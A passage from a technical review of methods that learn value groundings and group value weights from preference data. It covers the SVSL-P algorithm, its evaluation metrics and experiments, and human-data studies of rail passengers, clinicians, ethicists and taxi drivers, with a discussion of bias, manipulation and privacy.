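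The agents answer simpler questions than the experts who gave graded comparisons. For each pair of trajectories, an agent says which one is better or that they are equal, once for each value and once overall. One entry in the data is therefore

(τ, τ′, y, y_v₁, …, y_vₘ)

where y is the overall judgement and each label is 1, 0.5 or 0. Such answers do not fix the scale of a value, although the overall judgements carry some information about how gaps on different values compare.

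### Four measures of a grouping

**Discordance** is the share of pairs in a set S that two rankings order differently:

d_S(≼₁, ≼₂) = (pairs in S ordered differently) / |S|

The other three measures build on it. J is the set of agents, D_j is the set of pairs that agent j judged, and D contains every agent's pairs.

- **Coherence** measures how well the shared grounding agrees with the agents about one value: CHR(v) = 1 − (1/|J|) Σ d_Dⱼ(learned ranking for v, agent j's ranking for v). The coherence of the whole grounding is the average over the values.
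- **Representativeness** measures how well each group's weights predict its members' overall judgements: REPR = 1 − (1/|J|) Σ d_Dⱼ(ranking of j's group, agent j's overall ranking).
- **Conciseness** is the discordance between the two most similar groups: CONC = min d_D(ranking of group l, ranking of group l′).

Suppose three drivers, Ana, Ben and Cleo, judge the same four pairs of trips. The table shows how much better the first trip in each pair scores on each value according to the shared grounding, and which trip each driver prefers overall.

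| Pair | Efficiency lead | Sustainability lead | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.8 | first | second | second |
| 2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | first | first | second |
| 3 | 0.4 | −0.4 | first | first | second |
| 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | first | first | first |

Efficiency weights of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce the choices of Ana, Ben and Cleo, with the remaining weight on sustainability. Ben differs from Ana on one pair and from Cleo on two, so if there are two groups, he belongs with Ana. If their group uses Ana's weights, the only mismatch is Ben's choice on pair 1. Representativeness is 1 − (0 + 0.25 + 0)/3 = 0.917. The two groups disagree on three of the four pairs, so conciseness is 0.75.

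Everyone agrees about efficiency, so its coherence is 1. On sustainability, Cleo also counts noise and considers the first trip in pair 4 more sustainable, contrary to the shared grounding. The coherence for sustainability is therefore 1 − (0 + 0 + 0.25)/3 = 0.917, and the coherence for the whole grounding is 0.958.

More groups usually raise representativeness and lower conciseness. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues look for the most coherent grounding, and given that grounding, for the groups that minimise

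Γ = (1 − REPR) / (1 + CONC)

Here Γ is 0.083/1.75 = 0.048. Giving the first group Ben's weights instead would represent the drivers equally well, but would lower conciseness to 0.5 and raise Γ to 0.056. The criterion therefore favours the more extreme description of the group. It also does little to discourage splitting the drivers into more groups. With one group per driver, representativeness is 1 and Γ is 0, however similar the groups are.

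### The algorithm step by step

A separate neural network computes the reward for each value, and each group has its own weights, which are positive and add up to 1. The designer sets only the maximum number of groups.

1. **Start from fixed data.** An earlier algorithm, SVSL, fits rewards, weights and groups to a fixed set of comparisons until representativeness and the coherence of every value reach 0.85. It comes from *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, which dealt with single choices instead of sequences.
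2. **Act.** Pick one group's weights at random, take an action using the current policy for those weights, and store the result. Some actions are random, so that the policy encounters new situations.
3. **Ask.** After every 500 or 800 actions, depending on the environment, show a random selection of agents pairs of trajectories from this stored experience. Each agent judges every pair on each value and overall.
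4. **Assign.** Put each agent in the group whose weights disagree least with a sample of her overall judgements.
5. **Update the rewards and weights.** Use gradient descent to reduce

   loss = (misfit to overall judgements) − (distance between groups) + Σ λᵢ · (misfit to judgements about value vᵢ)

   then repeat steps 4 and 5 once and recompute the rewards of the stored actions.
6. **Update the policy.** Train one network that takes any weights as input and estimates the future score of each action on each value. Return to step 2.

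The misfit terms are the same cross-entropy loss used for graded comparisons, but with yes/no labels. One equation in the supplement subtracts the last term, which would reward misfit, but the pseudocode adds it. The multipliers λᵢ prevent the fit to overall judgements from distorting the grounding, which defines what each value means. When coherence drops below the best level so far, the algorithm raises the multiplier of the value whose coherence has fallen furthest. It also merges groups whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

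Alternating between steps 4 and 5 can get stuck, because agents in the wrong group shift its weights towards their own and then fit it well. SVSL reduces this risk by keeping several candidate solutions and occasionally adding or removing a group at random.

A policy can exploit errors in the learned reward. To correct these errors, the agents answer new questions during training, judging the behaviour that the policy produces.

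### Two societies with known answers

The first society consists of 15 firefighters, three for each of five sets of weights. The environment is the same as before, except that aggressive suppression now scores 0.7 on proximity instead of 0.5. The formula for evacuation still has the reversed sign for knowledge. The second society has 28 drivers, two for each of 14 sets of weights, in the simulated car environment of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues. The car has to reach a destination (achievement), respect pedestrians (safety) and avoid bumpy areas (comfort).

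The researchers chose weights whose best policies cover all the trade-offs that a standard algorithm had found using the true rewards. They generated 200 trajectories for each agent. Of these, 80% came from a policy that follows the agent's weights but acts randomly a tenth of the time, and the rest came from a random policy. They drew 200 pairs for each type of judgement and kept half for testing. They derived all the judgements from the true rewards, and members of a society shared the same grounding.

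The researchers compared SVSL-P with SVSL, which learned only from the fixed data, and PbMORL, which Mu, Luan and Jia (2025) designed in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* to learn policies for every possible trade-off. PbMORL needs a teacher who can say which of two trajectories is better under any given weights, which few people could do for weights other than their own. Because PbMORL doesn't form groups, the researchers gave it evenly spaced sets of weights, assigned each agent to the set that fit best and discarded sets with no agents.

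The tables give averages and standard deviations over ten runs. Hypervolume measures the range of trade-offs that the groups' policies achieve, and higher is better. Maximum utility loss is the largest loss in utility, across all sets of weights, from using one of these policies instead of the best reference policy.

| Firefighters (5 true sets of weights) | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
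| Groups found | 2 | 2–4 | 4–5 |
| Representativeness | 0.915 ± 0.022 | 0.922 ± 0.008 | 0.968 ± 0.010 |
| Coherence, professionalism | 0.860 ± 0.042 | 0.863 ± 0.009 | 0.967 ± 0.014 |
| Coherence, proximity | 0.858 ± 0.019 | 0.920 ± 0.012 | 0.951 ± 0.009 |
| Conciseness | 0.163 ± 0.055 | 0.067 ± 0.047 | 0.049 ± 0.016 |
| Hypervolume (true rewards: 40.52) | 0 | 31.39 ± 2.98 | 38.83 ± 1.45 |
| Maximum utility loss | 46.65 ± 1.31 | 1.24 ± 0.58 | 0.17 ± 0.29 |

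| Drivers (14 true sets of weights) | SVSL | PbMORL | SVSL-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups found | 1–5 | 5–9 | 4–6 |
| Representativeness | 0.771 ± 0.112 | 0.890 ± 0.013 | 0.908 ± 0.013 |
| Coherence, achievement | 0.775 ± 0.134 | 0.884 ± 0.038 | 0.886 ± 0.015 |
| Coherence, safety | 0.682 ± 0.139 | 0.750 ± 0.044 | 0.883 ± 0.009 |
| Coherence, comfort | 0.628 ± 0.165 | 0.649 ± 0.043 | 0.748 ± 0.023 |
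| Conciseness | 0.051 ± 0.031 | 0.031 ± 0.006 | 0.044 ± 0.012 |
| Hypervolume (true rewards: 1.233) | 0.475 ± 0.462 | 1.191 ± 0.024 | 1.175 ± 0.026 |
| Maximum utility loss | 18.56 ± 12.06 | 1.78 ± 0.67 | 1.52 ± 0.64 |

SVSL-P clearly did best with the firefighters. With the drivers, it learned safety and comfort better than PbMORL but represented the agents only slightly better, and its policies covered a slightly smaller range of trade-offs. Its conciseness was lower than SVSL's in both societies, partly because SVSL found too few groups. All ten runs used the same datasets, so the standard deviations show how much training varies, not how much the results would differ in another society.

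The paper also reports Γ, where lower is better, and SVSL-P has the lowest value in both societies. But two of the figures for the drivers are inconsistent with the other results. PbMORL's Γ is reported as 0.130, but its representativeness of 0.890 means Γ can't exceed 0.110. SVSL's is reported as 0.139, but its averages give about 0.22. SVSL-P's 0.088 is consistent with the other results and would still be the lowest if the two figures were corrected.

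### High agreement with useless policies

SVSL predicted 91.5% of the firefighters' overall judgements on new pairs, but its policies performed very poorly. Their loss of about 46 is roughly what a firefighter would suffer by spending almost all 50 steps on pointless actions. A learned reward slightly above zero for one such action would be enough to cause this, because the policy could keep repeating the action until time ran out. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues conclude that SVSL's rewards did not generalise to the environment.

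Representativeness is therefore a lenient measure, partly because it includes pairs on which everyone agrees. In the toy society, a single group with Ben's weights would score 0.75, but only 0.667 without pair 4. *Personalized RewardBench (2026)*, a test for models that score chatbot responses for individual users, addresses this problem by pairing responses that are both of high general quality and differ mainly in how well they suit the user's personal preferences. Selecting trajectories in a similar way would show how much the groups found by SVSL-P add to a single set of weights.

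The groups are only partly right. SVSL-P sometimes found two groups with different preferences but the same policy. For the firefighters, only 47.1% of the groups' weights led to a policy exactly on the true set of best trade-offs, although the other policies were close to it. The figure for PbMORL was 40.8%. Finding five groups of drivers instead of 14 may be reasonable if many of the true weights rank most trips the same way, but a developer could not tell from the result how many kinds of driver there are.

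The results were weakest for comfort. The learned grounding was wrong on about a quarter of the pairs, even though all the drivers meant the same thing by comfort and answered without error. Ties may partly explain this, since two trips that avoid every bump are equally comfortable, but a neural network rarely gives two trips exactly the same score.

### Millions of answers

According to the settings in the supplement, SVSL-P collected new judgements 400 times for the firefighters, each time showing 300 pairs to each of 11 agents. This gives an estimated 1.32 million judged pairs and almost 4 million answers, since each pair was judged on two values and an overall preference. For the drivers, the settings give an estimated 750,000 judged pairs and 3 million answers.

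| | Fixed training data | New answers, SVSL-P | New answers, PbMORL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | 4,500 | 3.96 million | about 1.5 million |
| Drivers | 11,200 | 3 million | about 0.94 million |

Each firefighter would judge 88,000 pairs, which would take 244 hours at ten seconds per pair. SVSL-P needs two to three times as many answers as PbMORL, though each question is less demanding because agents only have to report their own views. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues describe SVSL-P's feedback as less intensive than PbMORL's, but acknowledge that real applications would require fewer queries.

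SVSL-P also received several hundred times as many answers as SVSL, which had only the fixed data. SVSL-P's advantage could therefore come from the amount of data as well as from asking about the current policies. Giving SVSL the same number of random comparisons would separate the two explanations.

### When a minority means something else

Cleo is an example of what happens when the assumption of shared meanings fails.

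Suppose she actually gives sustainability 90% of the weight. On pairs 1 to 3 she agrees with the shared grounding and chooses the more sustainable trip. On pair 4 she chooses the first trip because, counting noise, she considers it more sustainable. Under the shared grounding, that choice gives up sustainability for speed, and only sustainability weights between 50% and 75% reproduce all four of her choices. The algorithm therefore underestimates her commitment to sustainability because she means something different by it.

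Cleo's recommendations then go wrong even on trips where she and the others agree about sustainability. If one trip leads by 0.9 on efficiency and trails by 0.25 on sustainability, all the inferred weights favour it, but she would choose the other trip. Representativeness does not reveal the problem because her group predicts all four of her judgements correctly.

The effect can be more extreme when the meanings conflict. In uHelp, the community that supported older people would have opposed many decisions that are fair if fairness means balanced give and take. The weights can't be negative, so the best fit for this community might put almost no weight on fairness. Someone reading the weights would then conclude that its members don't care about fairness, when they mean something different by it.

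A minority also changes the shared grounding slightly. SVSL-P replaces the labels 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1 to avoid overconfident predictions. If everyone considers one trip more sustainable, the best-fitting gap for that pair is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.2. If 10% disagree, the average label is 0.82 and the gap shrinks to 1.5, as if the trips differed less in sustainability. The majority still determines which trip ranks higher, but sustainability counts for about a third less when the algorithm weighs it against other values.

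Such a minority lowers coherence only slightly. If a share q of the agents disagree with the grounding on a share r of their pairs, and everyone else agrees completely, coherence is 1 − qr. If 5% of agents disagree on 40% of their pairs, coherence is 0.98, the same as if every agent disagreed on a random 2%. In the firefighter experiment, coherence was only 0.951 to 0.967 even though nobody disagreed, so learning errors alone would have hidden this minority. Training would not correct the problem either, because the multipliers respond to the best coherence achieved so far rather than a perfect score.

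Averaging hides these agents, but the data contain enough information to find them. Researchers could report coherence for each agent. The lowest score would be 0.60 in the society with the minority and about 0.98 in the other. If the agents with low scores also agreed with one another about which trips were more sustainable, this would be good evidence that they shared a second meaning of sustainability rather than answered carelessly.

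A developer could then learn a separate grounding for them, but a small group would have to supply all the comparisons for it. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues mention groundings for individual agents as future work.

### Other ways to handle diverse preferences

Most other methods for diverse preferences were designed for chatbots. They are usually motivated by the failure of a single reward to suit everyone. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization (2026)* gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A reward model trained on both users' choices scores the two responses about equally and satisfies neither user.

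One solution is to train a single policy that takes the groups into account. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method from which SVSL borrowed its clustering procedure, groups people by their preferences and trains one policy for the group that it serves worst. In the running example, the city centre and the highway score −1.84 and −1.92 for drivers with Ana's weights, and −1.92 and −1.56 for drivers with the weights inferred for Cleo. A single policy that maximises the lower of the two groups' scores takes the highway on 18% of trips and gives both groups about −1.85. This is almost ideal for the first group, but the second could score −1.56 with its own policy. A single policy makes more sense when people have to share the outcome, as with a bus route.

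At the other extreme, user embeddings describe each person by a list of numbers. *Rethinking Personalized Generation (2026)* compares several such methods. Some fit the numbers to a user's labelled comparisons, while one, VPL, uses a network to infer them directly from the comparisons. All of them need labelled comparisons from each user, which only one of the study's dataset families could provide. SVSL-P avoids embeddings and its weights are easier to read, but its designers acknowledge that it needs more data for new agents.

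LoRe, a 2025 method, is mathematically closest to a shared grounding with individual weights. It learns a set of reward directions that all users share, and a weight for each user on each direction (*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity (2026)*). Unlike the values in a shared grounding, these directions have no names. LoRe has no labels for which response is more honest or more polite, so it finds whatever directions best explain people's choices.

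This can help minorities, because if enough people understand fairness differently, their meaning can become a separate direction without anyone having to list it beforehand. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment (2026)* also allows negative weights, so a user can oppose what others favour. But a developer has to work out afterwards what each direction means, and there may be no unique answer. When weights can be negative, replacing two directions with their sum and difference and adjusting everyone's weights gives exactly the same rewards. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* makes interpretation somewhat easier by separating the preferences users share from those on which they differ.

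Multi-objective reward models for chatbots learn a separate score for each named goal and combine the scores when the chatbot responds, so the weights can change from user to user. Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues note that one such model, published by Wang and colleagues in 2024, adapts to new users, but that it is unclear how to use it to analyse groups of users. The named scores can misrepresent a minority for the same reason that a shared grounding can.

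None of these reward models requires a separate policy for every user. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax (2026)* lists options that take less compute, such as having one shared chatbot generate several responses and using the individual's reward model to pick the best. A navigation system could do the same with a few candidate routes, scoring each with the shared grounding and the driver's own weights. It would then not need a policy for her group, but it could only recommend one of those candidates.

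## What data from people have shown

Studies with human data can check a learned grounding only against what people choose or judge because, unlike the simulations, they have no true reward to compare it with. Few such studies exist, and most specify part of the problem by hand.

### Swiss rail passengers and three values

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt, Ossowski and Degli-Esposti first applied SVSL, the algorithm that groups agents using a fixed set of comparisons, to human choices in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*. They used a Swiss dataset from Vrtic and Axhausen's 2002 study of tilting trains, in which 388 people each answered nine questions about which of two train routes they would take, giving 3,492 choices. The data include each route's travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

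The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They computed the judgements about each value from the route data rather than asking the passengers. The faster route counted as more time-efficient and the cheaper one as more cost-efficient. A route counted as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and a shorter headway. If it was better on only one of the two, which happened in 28% of cases, the researchers left the comfort judgement to the learner.

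The learned groundings agreed with every computed judgement in all ten runs. This shows that a neural network can learn "shorter is better" from examples. It is not evidence of what the passengers mean by comfort, which for many may depend more on getting a seat.

The algorithm uses the passengers' choices only when it learns the weights. With a single group, the model reproduced 80.7% of the choices and put 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers suspect that this high weight arose from the 28% of cases without a comfort label, so it may not mean that Swiss passengers hardly care about time or money. Suppose one train is faster and has fewer changes, but runs less often. If most people choose it for its speed, the learner can score it as more comfortable without contradicting any label, because the comfort network also receives time and cost as inputs.

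The supplement reports other ways of fitting the same data, which together show how much using the named values reduces accuracy. All of these results are for one group.

| How the model was fitted | Choices reproduced | Agreement with the labels (time, cost, comfort) |
|---|---|---|
| Groundings first, then weights | 75.0% | 1, 1, 1 |
| Both together, with groundings given priority | 80.7% | 1, 1, 1 |
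| Both together, with only a weak penalty for wrong groundings | 89.5% | 0.64, 0.90, 0.95 |
| Choices only, with no values | 96.4% | about 0.5 or lower |

The first two rows agree perfectly with the labels but differ from each other by almost six percentage points. The labels must therefore leave some of the meaning open, and in the second row the passengers' choices helped to determine it. The researchers defend using choices in this way with a small example. Suppose options A, B and C score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) on two values, and someone prefers A to B and B to C. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce her ranking. If C scores (0.3, 0.7) instead, the options keep the same order on each value, but no weights reproduce her ranking. A learner that fixed the groundings before the weights might arrive at the second set of scores and then be unable to reproduce her ranking.

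This is a good argument for fitting both together to predict choices. It is less convincing if the aim is to learn what a value means, because C's distance from A and B on each value then depends on a person's overall preferences. Graded comparisons would determine those distances without using the person's preferences, but the dataset has none.

The researchers conclude from the last row that the passengers' preferences are too complex for a weighted sum of simple values. That may be true, but the paper doesn't mention testing the networks on choices left out of training. The three networks together have about 2,700 adjustable parameters, not many fewer than the 3,492 choices, so memorisation could account for some of the 96.4%.

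### Three groups of passengers

With three groups, the model reproduced 84.5% of the choices, about a third of a choice more per person than with one group. Some improvement is guaranteed, because the algorithm puts each person in the group that best fits their nine choices and then measures the fit on those same choices. If someone answered by tossing a coin, a single prediction would match 50% of their nine choices on average, but the best of three unrelated predictions would match 64%.

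Better evidence comes from facts about the passengers that the algorithm never used:

- The largest group, about 262 people, gave 92% of the weight to comfort and resembled the whole sample, except that it had fewer business travellers.
- A group of about 88 gave 70% to time. Business travellers made up 23% of it, compared with 9% of the whole sample, so it contained about 20 of them where 8 would be expected.
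- A group of about 38 gave 89% to cost. Shoppers made up 16% of it, compared with 8% overall. This is about six people where three would be expected.

People on business trips plausibly care more about time, and the first difference is large enough to take seriously. The second comes from only about three extra shoppers, though shoppers also had lower incomes and fewer cars, which fits a concern with cost. The study is therefore some evidence that learned weights can reflect real differences between people. It can't show that the groundings reflect such differences, because the researchers supplied them.

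### Asking clinicians what a principle means

In *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues in Barcelona set out to learn from people what four principles of medical ethics mean: beneficence (benefiting the patient), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (respecting the patient's decisions) and justice (treating people fairly).

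Researchers began by talking to three doctors at Hospital del Mar over several months. For beneficence and non-maleficence, they arrived at a general form of equation that compares the patient's condition before and after treatment. In the simplest version, the score is the total improvement over a list of criteria such as frailty and pain. If a treatment lowers frailty from 2 to 1 and pain from 2 to 0, it scores 3. They expressed autonomy as three norms: to inform the patient, to respect her wishes and not to pressure her. They found no variables or norms for justice, partly because judging whether a treatment is fair requires comparing it with how other patients were treated.

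Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues gave medicine as an example of a field where people largely agree on what values mean. The discussions in Barcelona only partly support this, since months of talks with three doctors from one hospital did not produce a usable definition of justice.

The discussions were slow and reflected only three people's views, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a questionnaire that other hospitals could repeat.

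1. Five professionals examine 75 real patient cases and mark those in which an action might promote one principle and demote another.
2. The researchers vary the relevant details of these cases to create about 150 synthetic ones.
3. Ten doctors and nurses each predict how 15 of the patients would change after a given action. They see the diagnosis at this stage.
4. Each of the ten then judges 45 different cases, without the diagnosis. For each principle, they say whether the action promoted it, demoted it or did not affect it, or that they don't know. Every case gets three judges.
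5. A search program tries out arithmetic formulas and looks for the one that best fits the answers, with a penalty for every extra operation.

The result would be a formula that a doctor could read and dispute, which is an advantage over a neural network. However, the description mistakenly includes the clinician's own answer in the list of variables that a formula may use. A formula that returned this answer would fit perfectly and need no operations, so the search would always pick it. Removing the answer from the list corrects this.

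A more serious problem is that one formula Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest for autonomy conflicts with their treatment of it as a duty. If autonomy is a duty, some actions are unacceptable whatever their consequences. But the formula is a weighted sum of the three norms, so with equal weights, pressuring a well-informed patient who gets the treatment she wanted would still score two-thirds of the maximum.

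The paper's conclusion states that the researchers conducted the study, but it reports no formulas or results. The design is therefore evidence that hospitals could collect such judgements, but it does not yet show what clinicians mean by the principles. *Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) describes a next step, an algorithm that learns the clinicians' implicit definitions, uses them to compare the possible actions for a patient, and builds a protocol from the actions that best serve all the principles.

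Other researchers skip the learning and label the options directly. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) uses clinical dilemmas in which each option is tagged as promoting, violating or neutral towards each of the four principles. The rules exclude any case in which both options promote the same principle or both violate it. This keeps the dilemmas clear, but the tags never record that one of two helpful treatments helps more than the other, which is information a grounding function needs.

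### Principles from ethicists' verdicts

Learning ethics from judged cases is an older idea than this work on groundings. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presented a program that works out general principles in dialogue with ethicists. One example concerns when a car should take control from its driver. For each case, the ethicists say which action is better and rate how far each action satisfies or violates a set of duties. The program then uses inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules consistent with examples.

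In one case, a driver keeps drifting out of her lane with nothing ahead. Taking control is better for staying in lane by 2 points and worse for the driver's autonomy by 2, and the ethicists prefer it. After four such cases, the program had a rule under which an action is preferable if any of these conditions holds:

- it is better for staying in lane by at least 1
- it is better for preventing a collision by at least 1
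- it is worse by no more than 1 for staying in lane, no more than 1 for autonomy and no more than 3 for preventing harm to people

The fixed limits in these conditions let the rule express minimum requirements, which a weighted sum cannot. But a rule drawn from four cases can fail badly on the next one. In another of Anderson and Anderson's cases, the car is about to hit a pedestrian and the driver hasn't braked. Leaving her in control scores 2 higher on autonomy than taking control, and 2 lower on preventing harm. This satisfies the third condition, so the rule favours leaving her in control. The ethicists preferred taking control, and adding their verdict forces the program to revise the rule.

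The program also detects contradictions, which can help the ethicists find something missing from the list of values. If two cases have identical ratings but opposite verdicts, either the ethicists have left out a relevant feature or the rating scale is too coarse. They then have to add the feature or use a finer scale.

In a later test, ethicists gave the same answer as the program on 123 of 140 questions (about 88%). This is encouraging for the principles, but the ethicists supplied the meanings when they rated how far an action respects autonomy. The program learned how to weigh the duties against each other, which is closer to value system identification than to grounding. Anderson and Anderson also restrict the program to questions on which ethicists agree, because they think machines should not decide the others.

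### Taxi routes without named values

The studies of passengers, clinicians and ethicists all concern single decisions. Zhao and Liang studied sequences of decisions in *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022). Their method, a form of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning that doesn't require value iteration, learns a reward that can vary with the context of a trip. They applied it to the GPS traces of taxis on part of Shanghai's road network, and it predicted routes better than both other neural networks and the classical models that transport researchers use.

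This is good evidence that inverse reinforcement learning works on real traffic as well as on computer-generated trips. However, the test measured prediction, and the model has a single reward that covers everything the drivers responded to. We can't recover one value from that total using the traces alone. If R is the learned reward and somebody proposes a sustainability reward S, we can always write R = S + (R − S) and label the remainder "other motives". This works equally well for any other S, including a wrong one.

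The reward inferred from a taxi driver's routes may reflect other people's wishes rather than her own values. A passenger may ask for a particular route, and fare rules may make some routes more profitable than others.

### Values that behaviour does not show

Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that data on behaviour are not enough. They divide value inference into three steps:

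1. **Identification** finds out which values are relevant in a given context.
2. **Estimation** finds out how each person prioritises them.
3. **Aggregation** combines the individual priorities into one or more for the society.

Learning what each value means would have to come between the first and second steps, though it is not a separate step here. In the Swiss study, the researchers did the first step themselves by choosing three values, and SVSL did the second step and part of the third.

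Liscio and colleagues object that values are often implicit in people's thinking, so they may not be evident in what people do. People find it hard to reason about their values, can often express them only in concrete situations, and may form them in the process, but inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people know their own reward function. Liscio and colleagues also repeat Armstrong and Mindermann's point that one cannot separate people's preferences from their irrationality by observing behaviour alone.

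They propose that software should help people reflect. In their example, Amber takes part in an online discussion about COVID-19 rules, and her inferred priorities differ from those of society as a whole. This has three possible explanations: the list of values may leave out something that matters to her, the software may have misread her behaviour, or she may dispute that she differs from the others. Her software agent asks why she voted for a proposal, shows her which values it found in her arguments, and corrects its estimate with her help. Discussion with people who have other priorities can then help her discover her own.

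Liscio and colleagues propose this but report no experiment with it. If Amber forms her view while answering, the questions may partly produce the values they were meant to reveal, and different questions might have led her to a different view. In that case, there would be no true grounding for a learner to recover, only one that she accepts after thinking about it.

### Does asking about one value at a time help?

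Supporters of graded comparisons can reasonably reply that they ask an expert which of two trips is more sustainable, rather than inferring what sustainability means from anyone's behaviour. The question is also about two concrete trips, which fits Liscio and colleagues' observation that people express values best in concrete situations.

The reply covers only the values on the list, and for those it depends on whether people's answers can be trusted and whether different people give similar answers.

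Liscio and colleagues warn that questionnaires often lead to hypothetical answers that do not match real behaviour. They cite a 2018 study by Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets that compared hypothetical answers with real behaviour in trolley-style moral dilemmas. This mismatch mainly concerns questions about what someone would do or how much she cares, so it casts more doubt on the weights than on the grounding. It applies directly to the Swiss data, since the passengers stated which route they preferred and the dataset does not record which train they took.

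Answers to grounding questions can also be unreliable. A clinician who reads a short description of a patient may judge differently from one at the bedside who can see that the patient is frightened. People who care a great deal about a cause may exaggerate their answers about it if they know that software will act on them.

There is even less evidence on whether raters agree with each other. The Swiss researchers computed their labels, so they had no raters. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues planned to use three judges for each case, which would allow them to measure agreement, but they don't report any such measurement. The 88% from the test of GenEth is the rate at which ethicists agreed with the program, not with each other.

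Even if somebody reported a majority answer for most cases, this would not show that the clinicians shared an understanding. If three clinicians chose at random between "promoted", "demoted" and "not affected", at least two of them would agree in 78% of cases, or about 117 out of 150. All three would agree in only 11% of cases, so unanimity is much better evidence of a shared understanding.

The formula search could also hide disagreement. If it minimises the average absolute error and two clinicians answer "promoted" while the third answers "demoted", the best prediction for that case is "promoted", the same as if all three had answered "promoted". If nurses regularly see autonomy differently from doctors, fitting a separate formula for nurses would reveal the difference. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want to compare the two professions, although ten participants are too few for a reliable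 comparison.

A person's answer to a large survey about the importance of fairness does not show what that person means by fairness. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* cites the World Values Survey as evidence that people in different countries hold different opinions about values, and uses this to support giving groups different weights on a shared grounding.

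The reply answers the objection in principle, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it works. No study described here reports how well people agree when they independently compare options on one named value.

### Who is in the data, and what it reveals about them

The people in these studies are a narrow selection: Swiss passengers answering questions about trains, staff at one Barcelona hospital, ethicists, and Shanghai taxi drivers. Each sample may suit its own study, but applying the results to people outside the sample is a problem. For example, a comfort function based on rail passengers gives a developer no information about people who avoid trains because they can't manage the stairs.

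Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues ask only doctors and nurses, not patients, what autonomy means. They also rely on the medical team to report whether a patient understood the information or felt pressured. A patient who agreed because the doctor seemed impatient might answer differently from the team. Liscio and colleagues recommend involving a representative set of stakeholders, starting when the values are chosen.

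People may also deliberately give false answers. Liscio and colleagues point out that a single false report can have a large effect when the aim is to leave nobody too far from the consensus. Suppose nine drivers give efficiency a weight of 0.5 and a tenth gives it 0.6. The consensus that minimises the largest distance is 0.55. If the tenth driver claims a weight of 1, this consensus moves to 0.75, well above the 0.6 she actually wants. A consensus that minimises the total distance stays at 0.5 in both cases, but a minority that answers honestly doesn't affect it either.

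Privacy is a greater concern for weights than for groundings. An expert who compares the sustainability of invented trips reveals little about her own life. Learning a driver's weights requires data on her actual trips, which can show where she lives, works and sees a doctor. The weights are also sensitive because they amount to a claim about how much she cares about other people's safety or the environment, which might interest an insurer or an employer.

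People who let a taxi company record their position have not necessarily agreed to have their values inferred from it. Liscio and colleagues think that value inference should require people's consent and that people should be able to dispute the result. Synthetic cases like those in the Barcelona study reduce the risk for patients only if the researchers change enough details. Staff may still recognise a patient they treated if the synthetic case differs from the real one in only one or two variables.

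### People's behaviour over time

No one appears to have learned the meanings of named values from people's sequential behaviour yet. Work published since February 2026 has taken two approaches to the problem, but neither names any ethical values.

The dissertation *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) presents methods that learn rewards from sequences of human decisions in education and in clinical records. One of them, THEMES, allows the reward to change over time. Trained on only 18 demonstrations from earlier semesters, it predicted decisions in a later semester with an AUC of 0.899, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It did better than methods that did not model such changes. The dissertation ends with a classroom trial.

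This test is stricter than the Swiss one because the predictions were about a later period. It also raises a question for value grounding learning, which assumes that the reward for each value stays fixed. If people's rewards shift during a task, behaviour alone would not show whether their priorities or the meanings of their values had changed, just as behaviour alone could not explain why drivers avoided a polluted street.

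*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) describes a method that learns from people who step in to correct a robot. The method treats when and how a person intervenes as evidence that she prefers some situations to others, without assuming that her correction is the best possible action. It learns a "value" function in the reinforcement learning sense, which estimates how good a situation is for the person overall. The researchers tested this function by inferring people's goals and forecasting their next corrections, but have not yet used it to control a robot. It also worked for participants who had supplied none of the training data. The Swiss study, which does name its values, reports no such test on new passengers.
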